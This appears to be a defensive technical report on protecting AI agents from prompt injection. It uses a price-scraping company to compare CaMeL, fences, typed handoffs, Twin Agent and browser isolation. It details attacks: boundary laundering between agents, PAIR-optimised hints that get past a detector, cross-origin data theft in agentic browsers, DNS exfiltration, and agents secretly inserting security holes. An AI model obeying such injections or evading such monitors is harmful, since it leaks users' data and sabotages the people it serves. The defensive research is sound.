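The company can check a complete program before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's programs into a form that a model checker can analyze. This tool examines every possible path through a program for violations of a rule. One rule requires approval from the incident response team before an agent cuts a machine off from the network. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the program. For the fault task, the company could use a similar rule that requires a test and the engineer's approval before any plan installs a fix.

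### CaMeL's results

Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, claimed that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of CaMeL on AgentDojo showed much better security than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and a filter on the available tools, with a comparatively modest loss of utility (the share of tasks an agent completes correctly). CaMeL's developers also said that it did not fully solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and they may tire of approval requests.

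Later measurements support the security claim but show a larger loss of utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and found that none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. No attack succeeded, and utility was about 30%, less than half that of an undefended agent. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, because the policies blocked data movements that many tasks require.

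All three works present rival systems and report that their own systems complete more tasks, so their authors had less reason to make CaMeL perform well. Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose team includes one of CaMeL's designers, had the opposite incentive and still found that CaMeL substantially reduced task completion. They tested five models, without any policies, in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The reduction tends to shrink as models improve, although the trend isn't entirely regular.

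Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for several agents and found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this perfect result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model in large tests.

Much of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. Planning is even harder when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Hempel and colleagues report that defences with a fixed plan completed almost no work on open-ended tasks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance when they had to plan everything in advance, even with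 five attempts at each task.

These drawbacks hardly affect the supplier job. Its plan is the same every night, so a developer can write and test it once as ordinary code. The browsing process then needs a model only to read the pages. Finding a production fault is much more open-ended, so a single plan made in advance would probably fail often.

### Separate models in one process

The six patterns control which text each model sees and what that text can trigger, but they don't require separate processes or credentials. A developer could build CaMeL as one program that fetches pages, calls both models, runs the interpreter and holds the database password. If the software that converts a supplier's PDF to text had a bug, a malicious PDF could take over the whole program without influencing either model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing every agent as far as possible, in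 addition to using any pattern.

Hempel and colleagues identify a related gap in defences built into an agent's framework, which monitor only calls made through tools they recognise. If one of those tools can run a script, the script can open files and connections that the defence never checks. KAIROS therefore monitors the boundary of the virtual machine, where a tool call and a script produce the same kinds of file and network operations.

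The company can add the missing separation by dividing CaMeL's components between its two processes. The function that fetches pages and the quarantined model belong in the browsing process, under an identity with no production rights. The interpreter, the policies and the database account belong in the production process. When the interpreter reaches the line that looks up a price, it sends the supplier's name and the part number to the browsing process. The browsing process returns only a number, so the page never reaches the production machine.

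A sandbox doesn't replace CaMeL's checks, because it only limits which services a process can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injection can still send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL's policies address this by limiting which values a permitted call may carry.

Agents that are well protected individually can still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own instance of CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

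The first two agents followed their plans and never exposed the instruction to their privileged models. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the injected instruction and planned an extra email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It accounted for every attack that still succeeded against individual CaMeL agents in their benchmark.

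Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's privileged model receives a fixed instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and can refer to the content only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, and the success rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The price company would recreate the same fault if a model in its production process treated the browsing process's report as a request.

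### One agent that gives up its rights

A company might prefer to keep one agent and take away its production rights when it starts to browse. A fence is a rule that withdraws an agent's tools at a set point in its run and does not give them back. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves when a fence is enough to stop leaks.

The proof needs a definition of a leak. Security researchers often require that nothing an attacker sees depends on private data, a condition called noninterference. This is too strict for many useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant reveals private data when it shares its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting, but the user wants it to share them.

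Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. Both agents follow the same plan, and the same monitor allows or refuses each tool call. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be two possible values of the user's private data. The real agent leaks the difference between them if an attacker can send it the same text in both cases and see different results. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair whose difference it leaks, the attacker could also tell σ₁ from σ₂ by sending some text to the reference agent.

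By this definition, an injection that makes the assistant send a password reset code is a leak, because no request would get the code from the reference agent. An injection that makes it send the user's calendar isn't, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same information. But the definition doesn't measure how much an attacker learns. If the reference agent tells anyone whether a guess at a secret is correct, an attacker could in principle distinguish any two secrets by guessing, so a real agent that revealed the whole secret at once would still count as relatively secure.

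The fence theorem states that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if at the first untrusted read the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Before that read, the model has received no hostile text to follow. After it, the monitor silently refuses every injected call, so the attacker sees nothing from the call and the agent returns to its plan. The real agent and the reference agent therefore send the attacker the same messages. Dongol generated the proofs with help from Claude Code, and Isabelle, a proof-checking program, verified them. Any weakness is more likely to be in how well the assumptions describe a real agent than in the mathematics.

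The position of the fence matters. Dongol considers an agent that can send messages and reads both an email from an attacker and a secret:

| Fence | Order of events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the secret, withdraw the sending tool | An injection can send the secret before the tool is gone |
| Middle | Read the email, withdraw the sending tool, read the secret | The new secret is safe, but an injection can send private data already in the agent's memory |
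| Early | Withdraw the sending tool, read the email | The monitor refuses every injected message |

The middle fence resembles the switch from browsing to internal systems that Meta's Rule of Two permits. Dongol's result suggests that the switch is safe only if the agent has nothing private in its memory when it starts browsing.

### The theorem's assumptions

The theorem applies to agents whose plan is fixed before they read any untrusted content and is carried out by trusted software. The naive price agent doesn't qualify because its model chooses each tool call as it goes. The theorem also assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker can't see refused calls or learn anything from the timing or number of messages.

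An injected program can get around a fence that restricts only tool calls, because it can leak data without calling a tool itself. Suppose the plan reads an email and sends it back to its author, so the sending tool has to stay available. The injected program could overwrite the variable holding the email with a secret, and the plan would then send the secret. Dongol shows that a fence still works against such programs if it restricts reading as well as tool calls and the system discards everything the programs write.

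Reads are a particular problem for web agents because a site's owner can see which pages an agent requests. In another of Dongol's examples, an injected program reads one of two pages depending on a secret's value, and the attacker learns the secret from the server's log. Fixing the list of addresses before browsing starts would prevent this leak, but while such a list is easy to make for the 40 suppliers, it is not for an engineer's open-ended search. The theorem also excludes tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

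Relative security concerns only what an attacker can learn, so its largest omission for the price agent is hijacking that leaks nothing, such as the bolt supplier's trick. A fence that withdrew the database tool would stop the injected change, but it would also stop the updates the job requires. Relative security doesn't measure that loss, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that refused every call would be perfectly secure by this definition, so the company has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

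### When a fence can replace a split

A single agent can handle both steps if it does its production work first, gives up its production access and then browses. For example, it could update the price table from an internal file and then gather trade news for a buyer to read. It should clear private data from its context before browsing, since the data could otherwise leak through its page requests. Software outside the agent also has to enforce the loss of access. If the agent's process still has the database password in memory, telling the model to stop using the database doesn't remove its access.

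The supplier job has the opposite order, so the agent would get its database tool back with the supplier's notice still in its context. In Dongol's example of this mistake, an agent regains its sending tool while an old email is still in its context, and then follows the instructions in the email.

An employee's approval could restore the right to make a single change, but only if she approves the exact supplier, product and price. If she approved only the next use of the database tool, an injected change could use up the approval first, and the monitor would then block the change she intended.

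Otherwise the agent should get its rights back only in a fresh session that carries over nothing from untrusted text. Clearing the visible conversation may not be enough. Dongol models an attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware, in which a web page or document got the model to save an instruction in its long-term memory, and the instruction returned in every later conversation. The price agent would have to finish browsing, discard its context and memory, start again with the database account and receive only the checked prices. The new session would then do the job of a separate production process, so the company might as well build one from the start and never give the browsing process the database account.

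## What may pass from the browsing step to the production step

Once the company has split the job, a hijacked browsing process can affect the price table only through the data it sends to the production process. This data and the code that checks it on arrival make up the handoff. Sending more data lets the production process make better use of what the pages contain, but also gives an attacker more ways to interfere.

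### Formats from narrow to wide

The capacity of a handoff is the amount of information it can carry, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and a field with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A price in whole cents from 1 to 1,000,000 can therefore carry about 20 bits. An English keyboard produces 95 printable characters, counting the space, so 100 characters of text can carry far more, up to 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits.

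| Format | Example from the supplier job | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the part still on sale? | 1 bit |
| Choice from a list of 16 | Why is there no price? | 4 bits |
| Bounded number | Price in cents, up to 1,000,000 | About 20 bits |
| Opaque reference | The supplier's description of the part | None for the model, unlimited for the program that opens it |
| Short hint | A remark of up to 100 characters | About 657 bits |
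| Free summary | 2,000 characters about the page | About 13,000 bits |

An opaque reference works like the variables in the dual LLM pattern. A model on the production side can have the text behind `description-12` stored with a product without reading it, but the text can still do harm where it is displayed. If a supplier's description contains a script and the web shop doesn't treat it as plain text, the script runs in the browser of every customer who opens that product's page.

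Calculating capacity helps find fields that are wider than they need to be. If the price field had no upper limit, for example, an attacker could encode a whole paragraph as one very long number, which a model might then decode. Capacity also adds up across messages. If each of the 40 sandboxes reports 10 prices, about 8,000 bits reach the production process every night.

The number of bits that can pass is only a rough guide to danger, because the harm depends on what the receiver does with them. A single bit can cause a large loss if the production process pays an invoice whenever the browsing process answers yes. The 10-character command `rm main.py`, which deletes a file, carries at most 66 bits, fewer than four prices do. Ordinary code that expects four prices cannot run them as a command, but a model with a terminal might run `rm main.py` if it received that text.

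### Restricting the handoff to a few data types

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds a defence on this difference between numbers and text. It starts from the dual LLM pattern but lets the quarantined agent return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a developer-vetted list, alone or combined in records and short lists. Free text can pass to the privileged agent only as an opaque reference. The researchers argue that because none of the permitted types can express an instruction, an injection cannot reach the privileged agent.

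The experiments covered three agents, each built with and without the defence. The shopping agent handled 500 requests in a simulated web shop. In the attack, a customer review claimed that the product the user wanted was a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined agent turned each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent received only the median scores and the number of reviews.

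The calendar agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of invented people. In the attack, the other party asked for the user's whole calendar. The defended agent received the other party's suggested times as choices from a fixed list of one-hour slots. The privileged agent received the meeting description only as an opaque reference, so it couldn't read the text, but the stranger's text still went into the calendar, where another agent might read it later.

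The third agent fixed 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of programming tasks taken from reports on GitHub. Each attacked report also contained an instruction to create an unrelated file. The defended agent never saw the report. It received the bug's category (one of about 50), the likely size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning model used these to write three plans, and another model, which had read the report, picked one by number.

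| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not reduce performance in the two jobs where a few facts were enough. In the third, bug fixing, it reduced the number of successful fixes by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to explanations in the bug reports that did not fit into any field. They also needed considerable trial and error to choose the fields, using bugs they had set aside. The supplier job is much more like the first two.

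Jacob and colleagues enforce the format with a feature, offered by most model providers, that restricts a model's output to a given structure. This is enough if only the model is hijacked, but an attacker who has taken over the whole browsing process, for example through a malicious PDF, can bypass the model and send any data. The production process therefore has to check every field itself.

For the supplier job, the record for one part could look like this:

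```json
{"part": "B-440", "status": "found", "price_cents": 1240, "valid_days": 30}
```

The production code accepts only part numbers from that supplier's task file, a status of "found", "not listed" or "unclear", a price from 1 to 1,000,000 and a number of days from 0 to 365. These limits let each record carry about 30 bits of information. The code identifies the supplier by the sandbox that sent the file, not by the file's contents. It rejects the whole file if there is an unknown field, a repeated part or more data than the task could produce, and it doesn't copy the bad data into an error message that a model might later read.

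The price is in whole cents because decimal fields can hold unexpected values. In many programming languages, one such value is NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is greater than any number returns false. Code that rejected changes greater than 10% would therefore let NaN through.

### Labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that tracks where data came from. As Dongol describes it, FIDES labels every message and tool result by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and checks the labels on each tool call against a policy. A call goes ahead only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input. Under such a policy, the naive price agent could not change a price after reading a supplier's page, because the page would have influenced the decision.

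That rule would also block legitimate updates, so some information from the page has to be allowed to influence the production step. Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, suggest that the planning model could receive answers limited to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. Jacob and colleagues consider this similar in spirit to their own method, but say that Costa and colleagues mentioned it only as a side note and did not develop or evaluate it.

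The price company can use both types and labels. The type ensures that a price is a number between 1 and 1,000,000. The label records that the price came from the bolt supplier's sandbox, so the production code can refuse to write it in another supplier's row. A policy in CaMeL could enforce the same rule.

### Short hints in Twin Agent

The bug-fixing results show how much an agent can lose when no text crosses. In *Twin Agent* (July 2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues try to recover that loss by letting a little text through. Their system has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and everything the Safe Agent has done so far, but can't carry out any action. The Safe Agent has the tools but never sees the untrusted text.

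Before each of the Safe Agent's steps, the Explore Agent works out what it would do next. If the Safe Agent lacks a fact it would need to make the same choice, the Explore Agent sends that fact as a hint; otherwise it sends nothing. The idea comes from video compression, which can make files much smaller by storing only how each frame differs from what the player could predict. Hints can be short because the two agents already share most of their context. The limit on a hint was 100 characters in two of the three tests and 200 in the other.

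The system truncates or blocks any hint over the limit. A detector, a language model with a short prompt, discards hints that look like injections. The Safe Agent is also instructed to treat hints as background information, not commands. The design relies on the assumption that recent models are hard to hijack with a short text, and harder still if the text must also get past a detector.

Hu and colleagues' main test, SWE-bench-injected, uses 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. They added to each report an instruction to delete a file or write a secret code into one. They also tested the design on AgentDojo and on 60 finance and customer-management tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent collection.

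| Test and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
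| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The agent fixed no bugs without communication, because it never learned what they were. Hints of 100 characters were enough for it to match the undefended agent's performance. Jacob and colleagues' type-based agent, using the same model, completed only 45.0% of a similar but not identical set of tasks.

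The AgentDojo average covers four groups of tasks with uneven results. Completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack but rose in the other three groups. The comparison slightly understates CaMeL's performance because Hu and colleagues cut its permitted retries from 10 to three to save computing time. CaMeL's developers had reported about 35%.

All of these tests used fixed injections, which are a weak test of any defence, so Hu and colleagues also designed an attack on Twin Agent itself. They used PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites an attack based on the target's responses, to search for hints of up to 100 characters that would persuade the Safe Agent. The attacking model had access to the detector's prompt. They added one of the 20 resulting hints to each bug report, with an instruction to the Explore Agent to pass it on word for word.

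The Explore Agent obeyed the attacker's order every time in a separate test, so the defence depended entirely on what happened to the hint afterwards. In the full runs, hostile hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases. In 11 of the 232, or 4.7%, the Safe Agent did what the attacker wanted.

When Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded. They conclude that the earlier successes were largely due to chance. That may be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because the reruns don't rule out a 4.7% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, all 55 attempts would still fail about 7% of the time. The researchers did not try an attack that adapts over several hints, because it would have cost too much.

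In the failure described in detail, the hint contained no command, only a claim that a file failed to load because a certain string was missing from the end. The Safe Agent found the file, read it, searched the code for anything that required the string, and still added it. A detector that looks for commands will have trouble with a hint like this, because a genuine bug report could contain much the same claim.

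In trials that limited hints to between 50 and 200 characters or set no limit, longer hints tended to help the Safe Agent complete more tasks but also made attacks more likely to succeed. The effect on completed tasks is uncertain because those trials used only 20 tasks. The limit applies to each hint, so at 100 characters per hint, a run of 30 steps could pass up to 3,000 characters. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

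Hu and colleagues state that their design has no formal guarantee and that a stronger attack might defeat it. A company might accept this risk when an agent is looking for a fault in production and an engineer reviews the fix. The risk is unnecessary for the supplier job, because the production process needs no text from the pages.

### Free summaries

A free-form summary lets even more through. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested one while comparing defences for multi-agent systems. In its version of the dual LLM pattern, a quarantined model summarises every tool's output, and the model with the tools reads the summary. The quarantined model is instructed to leave out commands, copy only plain facts such as filenames and numbers, and add a warning if the content looks suspicious. No code enforces these instructions, so a hijacked quarantined model could write anything in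 the summary.

In a test where several GPT-5.4 agents fixed different bugs in the same code, the summaries lowered the share of bugs fixed by 9.2 percentage points when no attack was under way. The researchers explain that the summaries left out details the other model needed. None of the other three defences they tried detectably lowered the share of bugs fixed in this test.

The effect on attacks varied:

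| Attack | Model | Success without the defence | Success with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks a browser agent to do something harmful | Qwen3-235B | 36% | 9% |
| A user asks for malicious code | GPT-4o | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| One agent secretly adds a security hole | GPT-5.4 | 72% | 48% |
| Two agents each add half of a security hole | GPT-5.4 | 30% | 24% |

The changes in the second and fourth rows are small enough to be due to chance. A monitor that judged each action separately did much better against the single agent with a secret task, reducing success to 12%.

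The harmful orders in these attacks came from the user or from the agents' own instructions. Hagag and colleagues did not test this defence against injections on web pages, which are what the price company faces, so the results are weak evidence about how well a summary would stop the bolt supplier. The loss of useful detail is more relevant, because it occurred without any attack.

Twin Agent's hints could carry far less information than a summary, yet using them barely reduced the number of completed tasks. This is probably because the Explore Agent has information about what the Safe Agent has already done and can pick out the missing fact, whereas the summarising model has to predict what will matter. The two projects used different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

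### False prices in the correct format

Typed fields prevent a supplier's page from passing instructions to the production process, but the values in those fields can still be false. Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from their threat model and acknowledge that an attacker could still mislead the privileged agent with a valid handoff. A hijacked browsing process can report `"price_cents": 900` for a part that costs €10.00, and the format check will accept it.

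An intruder who can add text to the supplier's page has more to gain from a false price than the supplier does. He could make the agent record a price far below the real one, then buy the goods cheaply from the trading company without the supplier or its other customers noticing. A model that misreads "1.240" as €1.24 could cause a similar loss without an attacker.

Range checks catch the crudest errors. Each product can have its own minimum and maximum price, so that a bolt never costs less than 5 cents or more than €20. A limit on how much a price can change each night catches more errors. If the production process rejects any change over 10% and keeps the old price until a person has looked at the new one, a €10.00 part can't fall below €9.00 in one night.

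A limit on each night's change is weak on its own, however, because an attacker can change the price again every night. Seven reductions of 10% bring a price down to 0.9⁷, or 48%, of its original value. The company should therefore also apply the 10% limit to the total change since an invoice or an employee last confirmed the price. A person will then have to review larger real changes, which means extra work in a year of rapid inflation.

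A second source can confirm a price if the attacker doesn't control that source too. The company might use an emailed price list, a distributor's page or its own recent invoices. Having another model read the same page is less useful because both models are exposed to the same hostile text. For a page whose layout rarely changes, a small program without a language model can read the number in the price column and compare it with the agent's answer. A notice on the page can't influence the program, though the program will fail when the supplier redesigns the page. If there are only two sources and they disagree, the production process can't determine which is right, so it should keep the old price and refer the discrepancy to a person.

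The reviewer should see the old price, the new price and the supplier's page, opened in an isolated browser, but no explanation from the browsing process. She can also check a random sample of the changes within the limits, but a small sample will probably miss an isolated error. If one of 300 changes is false, a sample of 10 has a 1 in 30 chance of including it. If 30 are false, the chance of including at least one is about 2 in 3.

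#### The largest remaining loss

Suppose the company sells each part for 25% more than the price in its table, and an employee has to approve sales of one supplier's goods beyond €20,000 a day. An attacker lowers the recorded price of a €10.00 part to €9.00, the lowest value that passes the checks. The company then charges €11.25 instead of €12.50. At that price, €20,000 buys about 1,778 parts, so the company receives about €2,220 less than it should each day (€1.25 × 1,778).

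If the recorded price can be too low by a fraction *e* and the daily sales limit is *C*, the largest daily shortfall is *C* × *e* / (1 − *e*). If someone compares the table with the supplier's invoices once a week, the week's shortfall can reach about €15,600. With only the limit on nightly change, the false price could keep falling, and the week's shortfall would be about €78,000. From the third night on, the company would be selling the part for less than it paid.

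If the price is too high, the company loses sales. If the supplier's goods normally bring in €5,000 a day, of which €1,000 is profit, the company can lose at most €1,000 a day, even if every customer goes elsewhere. The false low price is therefore the worse case in this example.

These figures are for one supplier. If one flaw in the model let an attacker exploit all 40 pages in the same week, the shortfall could reach about €620,000, so the company also needs a daily limit on total sales at recently changed prices.

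The calculation also assumes that the real price stays the same. If it rises by 40% and the hijacked process keeps reporting the old price, a check for changes won't detect the problem, because the table hasn't changed. The shortfall can reach €8,000 a day. The remedy is to give every price an expiry date, after which the company stops quoting it until a second source or a person confirms it.

### Leaks through choices

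A false price damages the table, but the handoff can also lead to leaks. Data that crosses it may influence what the production process does next, and an attacker may be able to see the result. Dongol illustrates this with an agent that uses the dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model with access to the user's private notes answers questions about an attacker's email, and a fixed plan sends a reply to the attacker. Without further protection, the quarantined model can copy the notes into its answer, which the plan then sends to the attacker.

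The next version, Tagged Dual LLM, adds tags like CaMeL's, and a monitor refuses to send the attacker any value tagged as private. Dongol proves that this version is relatively secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the monitor also refuses to send the honest reply, which is tagged as private too. The proof requires that the attacker can't see refused requests. An error message or public log that shows what the agent tried to send can leak the notes.

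In another version, Tagged Branch, the plan sends the attacker a 1 if the quarantined model answers one way and a 0 otherwise, instead of the answer itself. Both numbers are public constants written into the plan, so every message passes the monitor's tag check, which covers the contents of each message but not the choice between messages. But an injection can make the answer depend on the private notes, and then the attacker learns one bit about them from the number.

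CaMeL's developers designed its strict mode to close this gap by also tagging values according to the conditions that led to them. Dongol modelled only the normal mode. By his account, FIDES also enforces a kind of secrecy that does not cover such conditions, so it would accept Tagged Branch.

The price company could create a similar leak with ordinary code. Suppose the production process holds the secret maximum the company will pay for a bolt. To save time, it has the browsing process fetch the supplier's delivery terms only if the reported price is below that maximum. The supplier can see in its server log whether anyone opened the delivery page. If it changes its price each night to halve the range of possible maximums, it can find any maximum between one cent and €10,000 in 20 nights. None of the requests contains the secret, and the supplier doesn't have to hijack a model. The company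 can prevent the leak by fetching the delivery terms every night or not at all.

### What the production side may send back

Jacob and colleagues don't restrict data flowing from the privileged agent to the quarantined one. They reason that the quarantined agent doesn't choose actions, so nothing in its context can do harm. This is correct for injected commands, but it doesn't cover secrets if the quarantined agent can access the web, as the browsing process can.

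The same problem affects Twin Agent, because its Explore Agent sees everything the Safe Agent has done. In the bug-fixing tests this was safe enough, since the Explore Agent could not run commands or open pages. If the company gave that role to its browsing process, a hijacked model with an internet connection could see the results of every production query.

The production process should therefore send back only what the company would willingly show the supplier, and should choose it before the night's browsing begins. For the supplier job, this means the page's address and the part numbers, which are already in the task file. The timing and number of requests should not depend on private data either. If a task needs follow-up questions, they should come from a short fixed list, as in the search for a production fault.

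The production process also shouldn't report back to the browsing process whether it accepted a price. The 10% limit depends on the last confirmed price, which may include an unpublished supplier discount. An intruder who controlled the browsing process could submit a series of prices, note where the rejections began, and work out what the company really pays. Developers often add an acknowledgement so that the sender can correct its mistakes and try again, but the production process should instead record the rejection on its own side and leave the correction to an employee or the next night's run.

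## Websites that require a login

The supplier job has been easy to divide because anyone can open the 40 price pages. If 10 of the suppliers move their prices behind a login, the browsing process will need an account on each of those sites, although the company designed it to hold no credential that matters. Whether this is acceptable depends on what someone who took over one of those accounts could read and do.

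### Three kinds of account

| What the account gives access to | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | Free registration that opens a supplier's list prices | Create a dedicated account for the agent |
| Private data | A customer portal with negotiated discounts and past orders | Use a read-only account in its own session |
| A production system | A cloud console or a code host | Don't browse; call the site's API from the production process |

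If the account shows only list prices, the company can register a new one with a password it uses nowhere else and no payment card or delivery address. It should avoid signing in through a Google or Microsoft account, because a session with that provider may also give access to other sites. A supplier that took over the browsing process would then gain little more than a password to its own website. Registration usually means accepting the site's terms, which may forbid automated visits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

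A portal with negotiated discounts needs more care. The supplier already knows the discounts, but a rival could use a product review or advertisement on the portal to trick the agent into revealing them. A read-only account prevents a hijacked agent from placing orders or posting messages. Running the agent in a separate sandbox, with a proxy that allows only that portal, keeps the other nine portals out of reach. If the supplier doesn't offer read-only accounts, the proxy can block requests that submit anything after the login, although on some sites opening a page is enough to change something.

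The model doesn't have to be logged in to read a page. If a supplier's price list is always at the same address, an ordinary program can log in, save the page and pass the copy to a sandbox that has no account and can connect only to the model. A hijacked model could still misreport the prices, but it couldn't click on anything in the supplier's portal. The program will need repairs when the supplier redesigns its login form.

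The company shouldn't let an agent browse a site that is a production system. On a code host, for example, strangers can write bug reports and comments, and the browser session an agent uses to read them may also be able to delete the code. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Zenity's researchers described getting Gemini in Chrome to delete servers in Amazon's cloud, at a security conference in August 2026. An API call with a narrow token is safer because fixed code can check the call before sending it. If the job needs the bug reports, an ordinary program can download them with a read-only token and give them to a model in a sandbox without an account.

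### The same-origin policy

Logging in to several sites in one browser creates another problem, because an agent can undo the separation that the browser keeps between sites. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, a script from one origin can't read or change another origin's pages or cookies. If a bank's site is open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's scripts can't read the bank balance. The same is true if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in an iframe.

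The same-origin policy restricts only scripts. It doesn't stop a person from reading a number in one tab and typing it into another, nor an agent that controls the browser the way a person does. Suppose the company logs in to all 10 portals in one browser, and the bolt supplier adds a notice asking importers to enter the rival's current price in an enquiry form "for currency verification". The agent opens the rival's portal, reads the company's negotiated price and submits it in the form. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read another origin's data.

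In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested how far seven browsers allow this. They assumed that an injection could succeed and examined what the agent could then reach, rather than trying to write sophisticated injections. In January and February 2026, they gave each agent similar tasks on test websites and recorded what it read and did. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, in which the agent operates the browser itself.

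| Browser and agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With the user's permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With the user's permission |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through its chat memory |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes |
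| Brave Leo AI | No | With the user's permission |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Atlas in Agent Mode met the conditions for one site to steal data from another. The researchers demonstrated a complete theft only on Atlas. There, the user opens the attacker's page, which embeds a sensitive page in a frame, and asks the agent for a summary. An instruction on the attacker's page tells the agent to include the frame's contents and type the summary into a form, which then submits automatically.

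This version works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to embed it and its cookies still work inside the frame. A hostile advertisement in a frame can also use the attack to steal from the page around it.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. This is a real limit of the study, which shows what a hijacked agent could reach but not how often an attacker would succeed in hijacking one. The tests also couldn't always show whether an agent was unable to read a frame or its model refused to. The answer was clearest for Firefox, whose agent receives only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicks a button to summarise it.

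Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that agents in existing browsers frequently violated the same-origin policy by carrying data between origins, even without an attack. Their remedy, SOPGuard, applies the policy to the agent and asks the user to approve transfers between origins.

### Trust zones

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* gives a more general account. The security company divides a browser with an agent into four trust zones: the chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Almost every tool the agent has moves data from one zone to another, and Trail of Bits distinguishes four kinds of harmful movement:

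- injection, in which text from outside enters the chat context;
- context in, in which private data from a website enters the chat context and so reaches the model provider's servers;
- reverse context in, in which the agent uses the chat context to change the user's state in the browser, for example by logging in to a site;
- context out, in which data from the chat context leaves in a request to the outside.

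A prompt injection alone can make the agent give false answers. If the agent can also send data out, the injection can leak the conversation. If the agent can also read pages using the user's logins, this completes Willison's lethal trifecta and exposes every site where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits carried out this attack on real products, which attached the user's cookies to requests the agent made on its own. Where a product limited the agent to certain domains, the researchers had it put the stolen data in a request for a non-existent subdomain, such as `leaked-data.wikipedia.org`, which anyone watching the unencrypted DNS traffic could read.

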